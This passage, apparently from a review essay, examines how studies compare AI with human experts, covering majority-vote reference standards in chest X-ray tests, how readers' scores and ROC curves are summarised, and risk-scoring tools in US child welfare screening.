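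Now score a fourth radiologist, who is also right 80% of the time, against that vote. The two match when both are right (0.8 × 0.896) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.104), which adds up to 73.8%. More generally, a reader with accuracy a, scored against a standard with accuracy q, can expect a score of

score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

as long as the answer is yes or no and the errors are independent.

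Each panel member's own answer counts towards the majority vote, which raises their score. All three members agree in 52% of cases, so they all match the majority. In the other 48%, two of the three match it. A member's average score is therefore 52% plus two-thirds of 48%, which is 84%.

| Who the researchers score | Share of answers that are right | Share that match the panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
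| Radiologist outside the panel | 80% | 73.8% |
| Radiologist on the panel | 80% | 84% |
| AI that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 81.7% |
| AI that is always right | 100% | 89.6% |
| AI that copies the panel's vote | 89.6% | 100% |

The radiologist on the panel and the one outside it are equally good, but their scores differ by ten points. If the comparators sit on the panel, an AI that is right 90% of the time scores 81.7% to their 84% and appears worse. If they are outsiders, they score 73.8%, so the AI correctly ranks higher, but by less than its true ten-point lead. This is why Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the other three, and why Irvin and colleagues used five radiologists to label their 500 test X-rays and three different ones as comparators. A panel of five such readers is right 94.2% of the time, and an equally good outsider scores 76.5% against it.

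In the table, only an AI that repeats the panel's errors scores above 89.6%. Real radiologists also share some errors, and a larger panel does not correct those. One example from the CheXNet discussion is a patient with a weakened immune system, who may have pneumonia but a clear X-ray because the body isn't mounting the response that would show up in the image. Radiologists who see only the X-ray will say there is no pneumonia, however many of them are on the panel.

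Suppose the panel is wrong about 10 of 100 patients. An AI that was right about all 100 would score 90% against the panel. An AI that made the same 10 mistakes and 5 others would score 95%, although it was right about only 85 patients. An AI trained on radiologists' reports, as CheXNet was, is likely to learn the mistakes that radiologists share.

Agreement scores would be just as high if the panel were usually wrong. If all the radiologists in the example were right 20% of the time instead of 80%, the outsider would still match the vote in 73.8% of cases and the panel member in 84%. Nobody thinks radiologists are that inaccurate, but evidence of a panel's accuracy has to come from somewhere other than its votes.

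Sharma and colleagues compared radiologists with three AI models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5. The models disagreed with the radiologists about findings 32.3% of the time, about as often as the radiologists disagreed with one another (31.8%). Three senior radiologists also scored written interpretations of 300 X-rays without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, the human interpretations averaged 4.88 and the models' averaged between 3.83 and 4.19. These scores are also opinions, but they showed a gap between the radiologists and the models that the disagreement rates did not.

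### Expected accuracy, one X-ray at a time

The example with three radiologists treats every X-ray as equally difficult. The formula of Elangovan and colleagues, introduced earlier, lets difficulty vary between images by setting an expert's expected accuracy on each image to the share of the panel that backed the majority answer. It assumes that the reference standard is a majority vote among people with the relevant training, that a further expert would join the majority with the same probability as the panel's own members did, and that the label on one image doesn't influence the label on another.

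By this formula, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 images where the panel splits three to two, and a 99% chance on 100 images where nine in ten experts agree.

F1 scores also depend on how common the finding is. If m is the share of images that the panel calls positive and p is the expected accuracy, then

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

A radiologist who matches the majority on 90% of images can expect an F1 of 0.90 if half of the images are positive, but only 0.15 if 1% are. If 10% are positive and the radiologist matches the majority on 80% of images, the expected F1 is 0.44. Radiologists who agree on most images can therefore score as low as those in the CheXNet study.

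Elangovan and colleagues tested the formula on the 500 CheXpert X-rays, where they could compare the three outside radiologists with the five who had supplied the labels. They put the same yes-or-no questions to GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the accuracy of the radiologists and of Gemini 3 for three findings, grouped by how the panel had split. Support devices are tubes, wires, pacemakers and similar objects.

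| Finding | Panel's vote | X-rays | Formula | Three outside radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 97% | 98% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 80% | 79% | 72% |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
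| | 5–0 | 269 | 97% | 96% | 89% |

(For unanimous votes the team used 97% instead of 100%, since a sixth radiologist might still have disagreed.)

Disagreement among the radiologists was concentrated in particular images, as the formula assumes. If all X-rays were equally hard and radiologists erred at random one time in five, a radiologist outside the panel would match a unanimous panel about 80% of the time and a panel split four to one about 79% of the time. The real radiologists matched unanimous panels about 95% of the time, averaged over all nine findings in the test, compared with the 63% already mentioned for panels split three to two.

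The gap between radiologists and the AI also depends on how much the panel agreed. For support devices, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 26 points where the panel was unanimous and by 5 points where it split three to two. Gemini 2.5 scored better than its successor, Gemini 3, on the images with three-to-two votes and worse on the unanimous ones.

The models sometimes scored higher than the radiologists on F1. On the 50 X-rays where the panel split three to two over support devices, the four models averaged 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72. This lead is less impressive than it sounds, because F1 ignores correct "no" answers and, when half the images are positive, favors readers who say yes too often. The panel's majority said yes to 29 of the 50, so a program that always said yes would have scored 0.73. For enlarged hearts, such a program would have scored 0.67 on the contested images, the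 same as Gemini 3 and higher than the radiologists' 0.64. On accuracy, the radiologists stayed ahead on the contested images for all three findings.

Some of the unanimous results have the opposite problem. Elangovan and colleagues highlight enlarged hearts, for which Gemini 3's F1 was 0.02 below the radiologists' overall but 0.35 below on the unanimous images. Only six of the 162 unanimous images (3.7%) were positive, so one or two different answers would have changed the gap a great deal. The difference in accuracy on the same images, 98% against 91%, is smaller and more reliable.

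The paper's other medical test used about 200,000 mammograms from a screening programme. No additional radiologist had read them, so the team simulated one by drawing answers at random from the existing labels. The simulated radiologist matched the formula almost perfectly, but this method guaranteed a match, so the result isn't evidence for the formula.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of images and the share of positives at each. They would not draw conclusions about a system from its overall score on yes-or-no questions when that score is below 80%. These rules are sensible, and the CheXpert results show how much an overall average can hide.

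### Ambiguous images and careless panels

The formula's main weakness is that it uses the panel's votes both as the answer key and as the measure of difficulty. A split vote may mean that the image is ambiguous or that some of the panel read it badly, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

Suppose five rushed radiologists read 100 X-rays that all show a clearly visible catheter, and each radiologist overlooks it 40% of the time. The panel will split three to two on about 58 of the images, and its majority will find the catheter in about 68. A careful radiologist who sees all 100 catheters will therefore score only about 68% against the majority. By the formula, no expert should expect to do better than 60% on the 58 contested images, although the careful radiologist was right about all of them.

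Something milder may have happened in the CheXpert panel. Where it split four to one over support devices, the outside radiologists sided with the majority 90% of the time, while the formula predicts 80%. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance with 105 images. Support devices are manufactured objects with sharp edges, so the dissenting radiologist had probably often overlooked one. For findings that require more judgment, the outside radiologists did not side with the majority so much more often than predicted. Their rate was within one percentage point of the prediction for enlarged hearts and seven points below it, at 73%, for atelectasis.

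When errors are spread evenly across images, the formula also overstates the score an outsider can expect. In the example with three radiologists who are each right 80% of the time, the average share backing the majority is 84%. A panel member gets that score because their own vote helped decide the majority, while an equally accurate outsider gets 73.8%. The bias shrinks as the panel grows, and Elangovan and colleagues say the observed share becomes a better estimate with more opinions per image.

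Confirmed diagnoses can show which kind of disagreement a split represents, and Kim, You and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, had them for some of their patients. They studied 60 people in South Korea whose lung-cancer screening scans had been read first at one of 29 smaller hospitals and then again by chest specialists at a large one. The two readings put half of the patients in different risk categories, with a kappa of only 0.30. A chest specialist who read the scans again without any clinical information agreed much better with the large hospital's readings, with a kappa of 0.82. This specialist was one of the three who had produced the large hospital's readings, so some of that agreement is with their own earlier judgments.

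For 43 of the patients, biopsies, surgery or follow-up scans eventually showed whether they had cancer. The specialists had read 35 of the 43 correctly, and the smaller hospitals 21. Nearly all of the difference came from false alarms. Among the 25 patients without cancer, the specialists cleared 17 and the smaller hospitals 5. The comparison is biased against the smaller hospitals, because patients mostly reached the specialists after a suspicious first reading, and the specialists had more clinical information. Still, many of the disagreements had a right answer that one side could find, whereas a panel with one radiologist from each kind of hospital would have split evenly and made these scans seem ambiguous.

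Images that really are ambiguous pose a different problem. Elangovan and colleagues argue that where only 60% of experts back the majority answer, any reader, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of 60%, but this holds only for readers who vary as the panel does. Suppose that 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of X-ray positive, and no further test could show who was right. A panel of five will reach a positive majority on about 68% of such images. Another radiologist from the same population will match the panel 54% of the time, while an AI that labels every such image positive will match it 68% of the time.

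The AI in this example scores 14 points higher because it has learned to always give the more popular answer. It is no more correct, since there is no correct answer. Elangovan's team cites earlier simulations in which models scored 67% and humans 57% on very uncertain data, and considers a lead of that size unsurprising because chance alone could produce it. Always choosing the popular answer would also produce such a lead, and adding more images would not remove it.

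Restricting the comparison to unanimous images removes this advantage, but it also removes the cases where a better reader would be most useful. Radiologists already do well on X-rays that five of their colleagues read identically, so an AI can at most match them there. To find out whether it is better than radiologists on the contested images, researchers would need a reference standard that doesn't depend on the panel's votes, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

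## Which humans are compared, and how their scores are summarised

Even when every patient has had a biopsy, researchers who compare an AI with radiologists have to turn several people's results into a figure for human performance. That figure depends on which radiologists took part, how many there were and how the researchers combined their scores.

### Three readers and three verdicts

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReXVQA*, built a test of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from hospital radiology reports, so the answer key inherits any mistakes in those reports. On 200 randomly chosen cases, the best of eight AI models, Google's MedGemma, scored 83.84%. Three human readers scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. (The percentages fit 198 scored questions, of which MedGemma got 166 right and the readers 153, 138 and 130.)

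Pal and colleagues call this a milestone at which AI "exceeds expert human evaluation", and in places they call the readers radiologists, but the readers were radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. The paper's discussion also compares the best resident's 77.27% on 200 cases with MedGemma's 83.24% on the full private test of 41,007 questions.

The size of MedGemma's lead, and possibly its direction, depends on how the three scores become one.

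| Human baseline | Score | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three residents | 70.9% | 13.0 points |
| Best resident | 77.3% | 6.6 points |
| Majority vote of the three, if their errors were independent | about 85% | −1.2 points |

The last row is an estimate that assumes the residents' errors are independent. At least two of the three would then be right on 79.6% of the questions. If the panel followed the best resident whenever all three chose different answers, it would be right on about another 5% of the questions. Real residents share some errors, so a real panel would probably have scored lower, but we would need their individual answers to know by how much.

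A patient can expect the average score from a resident picked at random, and a hospital could get the vote's score by paying for three readings. The best score is harder to interpret, because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. The best of n people recruited at random can be expected to outrank n/(n + 1) of the profession, which is two-thirds for two people, three-quarters for three and 96% for 24.

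*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. But each task required only two of them, and the better of two experts is much easier to beat than the best of 24. The best score also partly reflects luck, since the top attempt is often one that happened to go well.

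Another study casts doubt on what the ReXVQA scores measure. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA's public questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. It beat the human average on the held-out questions by more than 10%. The model had evidently learned patterns in how the questions were written, and the residents didn't have half a million practice questions to learn them from. A model can therefore beat the residents by about that much with no skill at reading X-rays, though this doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the images.

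### Who took part, and under what conditions

Other studies describe their comparators more carefully. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested four trainees and four board-certified radiologists and averaged each group's scores separately, so readers can tell whether a model beat the specialists or only the trainees. Experts can also be tested outside their field. Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic study, for example, gave generalist physicians cases that would often go to a specialist.

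Human scores depend on the test conditions as well as on who is tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 153 participants mostly two-choice questions about images. Their accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image for only 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the participants' score with the brief view, but only 6 beat their score with unlimited time.

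Few papers give enough detail to judge such effects. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. About half had no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications the participants had, how long they had and what resources they could use.

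Differences between comparators also make it hard to combine studies. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, could not pool results even for a single task such as finding fractures on X-rays. The studies differed too much in their algorithms, patients and reference standards, and those of doctors working with AI also differed in the doctors' experience.

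### Why many cases cannot make up for few readers

Most claims about AI and experts concern a profession, but the evidence comes from a few of its members. Those few are a sample, just as the test cases are a sample of all the cases a doctor might see. If R readers all answer the same C cases, the uncertainty in their average score has three parts:

variance of the average = reader variance / R + case variance / C + residual variance / (R × C)

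Reader variance comes from differences in ability between readers, and case variance from some cases being harder for everybody. The residual covers the rest, such as a reader being especially good at one kind of case. Adding cases shrinks the case and residual terms but not the reader term.

Suppose that residents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 71%, and that half of the remaining variation in their answers comes from the difficulty of the questions. The average score of three residents who each answer the same 200 questions then has a standard error of 3.9 points. If they answered 20,000 questions each, the standard error would still be 2.9 points. Twelve residents answering the original 200 questions would reduce it to 2.8 points with 2,400 answers in total instead of 60,000.

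The three residents' ReXVQA scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 86% for the average resident's score. MedGemma's 83.84% falls within that interval. MedGemma beat all three residents, but an AI that could beat only 37% of all residents would have a 5% chance of beating three picked at random (0.37³). To show with 95% confidence that it beats at least nine residents in ten, MedGemma would have to beat 29 out of 29.

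Medical researchers have a standard way of handling this, called multi-reader multi-case analysis. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the US, describe its use in studies of AI tools for doctors. Several readers interpret a set of images with and without the AI, and the analysis allows for variation among both readers and cases, so the result can apply to other doctors and patients. The same reasoning holds when a study compares the AI with the readers.

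One version uses the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of cases at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the AI and the humans. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the gaps gives an estimate of how much the result depended on the choice of cases.

If the computer redraws only the cases, the analysis treats the readers as fixed. The conclusion is then that MedGemma would probably beat these three particular residents on more X-rays of the same kind. If the computer redraws the readers too, the analysis treats them as random, and the conclusion extends to the population they came from. This assumes that the readers resemble that population, which volunteers from a single hospital may not.

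Treating readers as fixed or random can change the results. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had four experienced chest radiologists and one resident rate the quality of scans reconstructed by different methods. The researchers treated the five as fixed because there were so few of them, then repeated the analysis with random readers as a check. The confidence intervals widened and three differences lost statistical significance, but most remained significant.

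A study can legitimately treat a small group of experts as fixed, but its claim then covers only those experts, and papers don't always word their claims that narrowly. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compares language models with three radiologists who had 5, 7 and 9 years of experience in mammography. Its main significance test accounts for the choice of patients but not the choice of radiologists, so a significant difference would apply only to those three radiologists.

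Random-reader analysis is also unreliable when a study has very few readers. From three residents, the bootstrap can draw only ten different groups, and no group can average more than the best resident's 77.27%, so the interval it gives is too narrow. Petrick and colleagues add that readers in these studies usually see images without the patient's history, and often see more diseased patients than they would in practice. Such studies are better at measuring differences between two ways of reading than at measuring how well doctors perform at work.

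### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

A multiple-choice test gives each reader one score, but a yes-or-no diagnosis needs two, because a reader can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the reader flags, or 1 − specificity.

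A reader can raise sensitivity by flagging more patients, but this also produces more false alarms. CheXNet shows this trade-off for its pneumonia program with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A radiologist who answers yes or no gives only a single point on that plot. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

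A simple model separates skill from strictness. Suppose a reader feels some level of suspicion about each patient, and these levels follow one bell curve for healthy patients and another, with a higher average, for sick patients. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime), and a larger d′ means more skill. The examples below give each reader's strictness as a threshold, measured from the average healthy patient in the same units.

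### The averaging trap

Now take two radiologists with the same skill, d′ = 2, and different thresholds.

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader (says yes easily) | 0.5 | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| Strict reader | 1.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of the two | – | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| AI with the same skill | 0.89 | 18.8% | 86.7% |

The two radiologists and the AI are all on the same ROC curve. But at the radiologists' average false-positive rate, the AI catches 86.7% of the sick patients, while the radiologists catch 81.2% on average. Averaging makes a difference in strictness between the two radiologists look like inferior skill in both.

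The gap arises because the ROC curve bulges towards the top left, so the midpoint between two readers' results falls below it. The gap grows as the readers' thresholds move further apart. With thresholds of 0 and 2, the averaged readers catch 73.9% of sick patients at a false-positive rate of 26.1%, while an AI of the same skill catches 91.3% at that rate. If both readers used a threshold of 1, there would be no gap.

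The averaged point describes the service patients would get if a hospital assigned them to these two radiologists at random, with a sensitivity of 81.2% and a false-positive rate of 18.8%. A reader with the same skill and one steady threshold would serve them better. The averages can therefore support a claim about the service as a whole, but not the claim that the AI is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, which is how most people would understand "outperforms radiologists".

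A related problem arises when a study allows some loss of specificity. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compared an AI with the average of four readers. The AI's sensitivity was 68 points higher for dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, which can be a sign of infection. The study also found its specificity "non-inferior", which here meant ruling out a loss of more than five points. But when readers are very strict, giving up a few points of specificity can raise their sensitivity a great deal. A reader with a d′ of 2 finds 37% of the sick patients at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 64% at a rate of 5%. Strictness could explain a good part of the 68-point difference, though probably not all of it.

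### Better ways to summarise readers

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that researchers who combine trials of medical tests solved this problem long ago by fitting a summary ROC curve through the points of all the studies, treating sensitivity and specificity as linked. The same method works with readers. It needs only each reader's counts of correct and incorrect answers on sick and healthy patients, and ordinary statistical software can fit the curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of the papers comparing AI with humans used the simple averages.

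They then reanalysed several well-known studies, mostly by reading the doctors' results off the published charts. In Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer study, the average of 22 dermatologists lay below the AI's curve, but the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI. Only 4 of the 22 were worse than the "average dermatologist" when judged by the shape of the curve.

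For CheXNet, averaging made little difference, and the number of readers was the bigger problem. The AI had an AUC of 0.77 and the four radiologists 0.73, but the radiologists' interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer think the AI's significant lead in F1 is unlikely to remain significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of readers.

Radiologists' points often cluster in one part of the chart. The rest of the fitted summary curve is extrapolated, so the area under it (AUC) depends partly on the formula chosen for its shape. The curve is most trustworthy near the radiologists' points.

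Researchers can avoid that guess by asking readers for ratings on a scale with at least five levels, plotting a curve for each reader, and averaging the curves. This method suits mammography because radiologists there already grade their suspicion. For lung nodules, radiologists normally report only whether one is present, so a 100-point scale measures something they don't do in routine work.

Another option is to compare the AI with each reader at that reader's own false-positive rate, then average the differences. In the example with two thresholds, the AI would match the lenient reader at 93.3% and the strict one at 69.1%, so the average difference would be zero. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by using a single radiologist, whose AUC was 0.934. This gives a clean curve but doesn't show how other radiologists would compare.

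### Separating skill from strictness

This leaves open how much real radiologists differ in skill and how much in strictness. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, answered this for pneumonia using records of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so assignment is quasi-random, or close enough to random to make the radiologists comparable, like asylum judges in the same court. Chan and colleagues checked this and found that patient characteristics that predicted missed pneumonia did little to predict which radiologist a patient would get.

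The asylum records gave one figure for each judge, the grant rate. Chan and colleagues had two for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of patients who went home without a diagnosis and came back with one within ten days. Nobody can count false alarms directly, because after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

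The two rates are nevertheless enough to compare false alarms. Let S be the share of patients who really have pneumonia, which random assignment makes the same for every radiologist. Correct diagnoses are S minus the misses, and false alarms are all the other diagnoses, so

false alarms = diagnosis rate + miss rate − S

S is unknown, but it cancels out when one radiologist's false alarms are subtracted from another's. The figures below are invented, per 100 patients.

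| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 3 more |
| B | 10 | 1 | – |
| C | 9 | 3 | 1 more |
| D | 8 | 2 | 1 fewer |

Radiologist A misses more pneumonia than B and also raises more false alarms. A difference in diagnostic threshold alone can't explain this, so A must be less skilled. C is also worse than B on both measures, even though C diagnoses fewer patients. D misses more cases than B but raises fewer false alarms, so D may be just as skilled but use a stricter threshold. This ranking requires only that the radiologists see comparable patients and that their missed cases are equally likely to be detected, not a model of how they think.

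In the records, radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If they had differed only in strictness, those who diagnosed more would have missed less. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists, diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% to 12.3% and miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rates at those percentiles differed by 0.7 percentage points.

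Chan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which radiologists choose their thresholds sensibly. On average, the radiologists behaved as if missing a case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist who struggles to tell pneumonia from other shadows, and who fears missing it, does best to diagnose more patients. Low skill therefore leads to a low threshold, which looks like caution to an outsider who sees only diagnosis rates. In the model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions much more than the ranking does.

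Comparing an AI with "the average radiologist" is complicated because radiologists' skill and strictness vary together. Suppose one radiologist is skilled and strict (d′ = 2.5, threshold 1.5) and another is less skilled and lenient (d′ = 1.5, threshold 0.5). Both catch 84.1% of the sick patients, with false-positive rates of 6.7% and 30.9%, which average 18.8%. An AI with a d′ of 2 catches 86.7% at that average rate, so it beats the average radiologist. But at the skilled radiologist's own false-positive rate it catches only 69.1%, so that radiologist's patients would be worse off with the AI, while the other's would be better off.

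A summary curve doesn't solve this. The method assumes that much of the scatter comes from readers choosing different thresholds on a shared curve, so a curve fitted to these two points would treat a difference in skill as a difference in threshold. Plotting each reader as a separate point beside the AI's curve at least shows how many readers the AI beats, and by how much.

The average human score also depends on which readers a study recruits and how they work. Chan and colleagues found that older radiologists, and those who read more chest X-rays, were more skilled. Better radiologists also took longer over their reports, though the reports were shorter. A study that recruits junior doctors, or hurries its readers through hundreds of images, is likely to report an average typical of the profession's weaker readers.

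## Child welfare screeners: outcomes recorded for only some cases

Chan and colleagues could count missed cases of pneumonia because patients who went home untreated tended to come back. Child welfare agencies have a much weaker check on their mistakes. Agencies across the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). For each call, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate the family (screening the call in) or not (screening it out). The law requires some investigations. Pennsylvania, for example, requires one for every allegation of abuse, so screeners there use their judgment mainly on reports of neglect and other risks, such as parents' drug use.

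Agencies can't investigate every family, and an investigation burdens the people involved. But a child may die if a screener dismisses the wrong call. So screeners try to pick out the riskiest calls, and several US agencies now give them a computer-generated risk score to help.

### What the records contain

When a screener orders an investigation, the agency learns whether the social worker believed the allegation, whether the family was offered help and whether the child later went into foster care. When the screener rejects a call, the agency usually learns nothing more unless someone calls again. These selective labels affect training as well as testing. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on investigated families learns how likely harm is among children a screener was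 already worried about, rather than among children in general.

Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples require every kind of case to have some chance of appearing in the data, a condition called positivity. If screeners always dismiss a certain kind of call, the data contain no outcomes for it, and a model can only extrapolate from other kinds.

The recorded outcomes are proxies. Researchers most often use removal, meaning that the agency places the child in foster care, usually within two years of the call. Caseworkers and courts decide on removal, and they can be as noisy or biased as the screeners. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which chose removal partly because such a grave step should depend less on one worker's quirks. But many children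 at risk need help at home rather than foster care, and an agency that ranked calls by the chance of removal would mostly investigate families it was going to separate.

An investigation can also change the outcome. A visit may lead to help that makes removal unnecessary, or to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. The risk score could affect the outcome too, if investigators know it and expect to find danger. The agency in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, avoided this by showing the score only to the team that screened the calls.

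### How far child welfare workers disagree

In the Norwegian audit described earlier, Nordmo and colleagues estimated the child welfare workers' inter-rater reliability at 0.50 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.60). They used Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for close ratings. Even with that credit, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. For some cases, the ratings looked much like random picks from 1 to 9.

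A common remedy for noise is to split a broad judgment into narrower ones. Six months later, 44 workers rated the same ten cases again, giving separate ratings of concern for three to five topics per case, such as violence or parents' drinking, which the researchers averaged. Reliability rose to 0.54, but the 95% interval for the change was −0.05 to 0.13, so there may have been no gain. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the narrower questions were no easier, since a worker still has to decide how much drinking is worrying. Level noise made up 28.7% of the total, up slightly from 24.7% in the first round.

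Nordmo and colleagues also describe a 2018 Spanish study by Mosteiro and colleagues, in which child protection professionals all read the same case description. Of these, 62% recommended keeping the family together and 38% recommended separating it. Two of them picked at random would disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), close to the maximum of 50% for a yes-or-no question. The professionals used similar kinds of argument but weighted them differently. This was a single case, and a clearer one would have divided them less.

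In British studies, Wilkins and Meindl asked child welfare workers to forecast what would happen to families. On average, the forecasts were close to chance, and the workers expected bad outcomes more often than they occurred. A model could beat that baseline without being very good.

All these studies tested people working alone. Norwegian agencies make their major decisions in teams, and the screeners in *Better Together?* discussed each call until they all agreed. Team decisions are probably less noisy than individual ones, so the figures above may overstate how much the decision about a family depends on who is on duty.

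### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has scored risk with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the county replaced in November 2018. One of its two models estimated the chance that somebody would report a child again within two years of a screen-out, and the other estimated the chance of removal from home within two years of a screen-in. Each model gave every child in the call a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores.

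The tool used county records on matters such as earlier child welfare cases, criminal justice, mental health and public assistance, but had no access to what the caller said. Screeners heard the call and could also look up the records, though *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that these contain hundreds of items per family. Cases with a removal score of 18 or more were screened in unless a supervisor overrode the default, which happened for 21% of the children concerned.

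The county commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from the 18 months after it was fully in place.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children screened in | 48.2% | 46.2% |
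| Screened-in children whose case led to further action, or whom somebody reported again within 60 days | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Screened-out children whom nobody reported again within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |

After adjusting for changes in the kinds of families reported, they estimated that the share of screen-ins that proved justified rose by about three percentage points, or roughly 24 more children a month. The improvement faded somewhat over time. It came almost entirely from white children, for whom the share rose from 39.3% to 46.4%, compared with 47.3% to 47.5% for Black children. The slight worsening among screened-out children was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

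This evidence compares screeners who have the tool with screeners who don't, so it can't show that the tool is better than the screeners. Other things also changed at the same time. Screeners began making formal recommendations to their supervisors, and the county stopped requiring home visits for children aged four to six. Both accuracy measures take the screeners' decisions and calculate how often they looked justified afterwards. Neither gives the share of endangered children whom the screeners identified, because nobody knows how many children were endangered.

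Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers who had access to the tool with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it to predict. Cheng and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because whenever the tool and the workers differed, the recorded outcome followed from the workers' choice. Suppose the tool gives a child a score of 17 and the workers screen the call out. Nobody visits, so removal becomes less likely, which makes the tool look wrong. But the family also gets no help, so another report becomes more likely, which makes the tool look right. The net effect could favour either the tool or the workers.

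In interviews, the workers also described a different aim, which was to judge a family's whole situation, including things the records don't cover. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found a similar difference in 46,544 Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. They trained one model to predict removal and another to predict the screeners' own decisions, then compared which investigated families each model ranked as riskiest. The removal model was better at identifying children whom the county later removed. The model that imitated screeners was substantially better at identifying families whose social worker believed the allegations, and families who were offered services. Which model does better therefore depends on the outcome measured, and a study that scores only removals uses the outcome on which screeners do worst.

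The tool alone would also have produced a larger racial disparity than the workers did. It would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, while the workers screened in 62% and 53%. Whether the workers' smaller gap is closer to the right answer depends on how many children in each group were at risk, which is unknown.

### Similar screen-in rates can hide disagreement

One hope for the tool was that it would make screeners more consistent, since they would all see the same score for the same call. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince tested this with the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 calls both before and after the tool was introduced. They adjusted each screener's screen-in rate for the families involved. The standard deviation of the 11 rates was 3.97 points before the tool and 3.52 points after it, which is not a significant change (p = 0.67). The spread in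 how often their screen-ins proved justified rose from 2.2 to 3.1 points, also not a significant change, although the evaluation's text describes it as falling.

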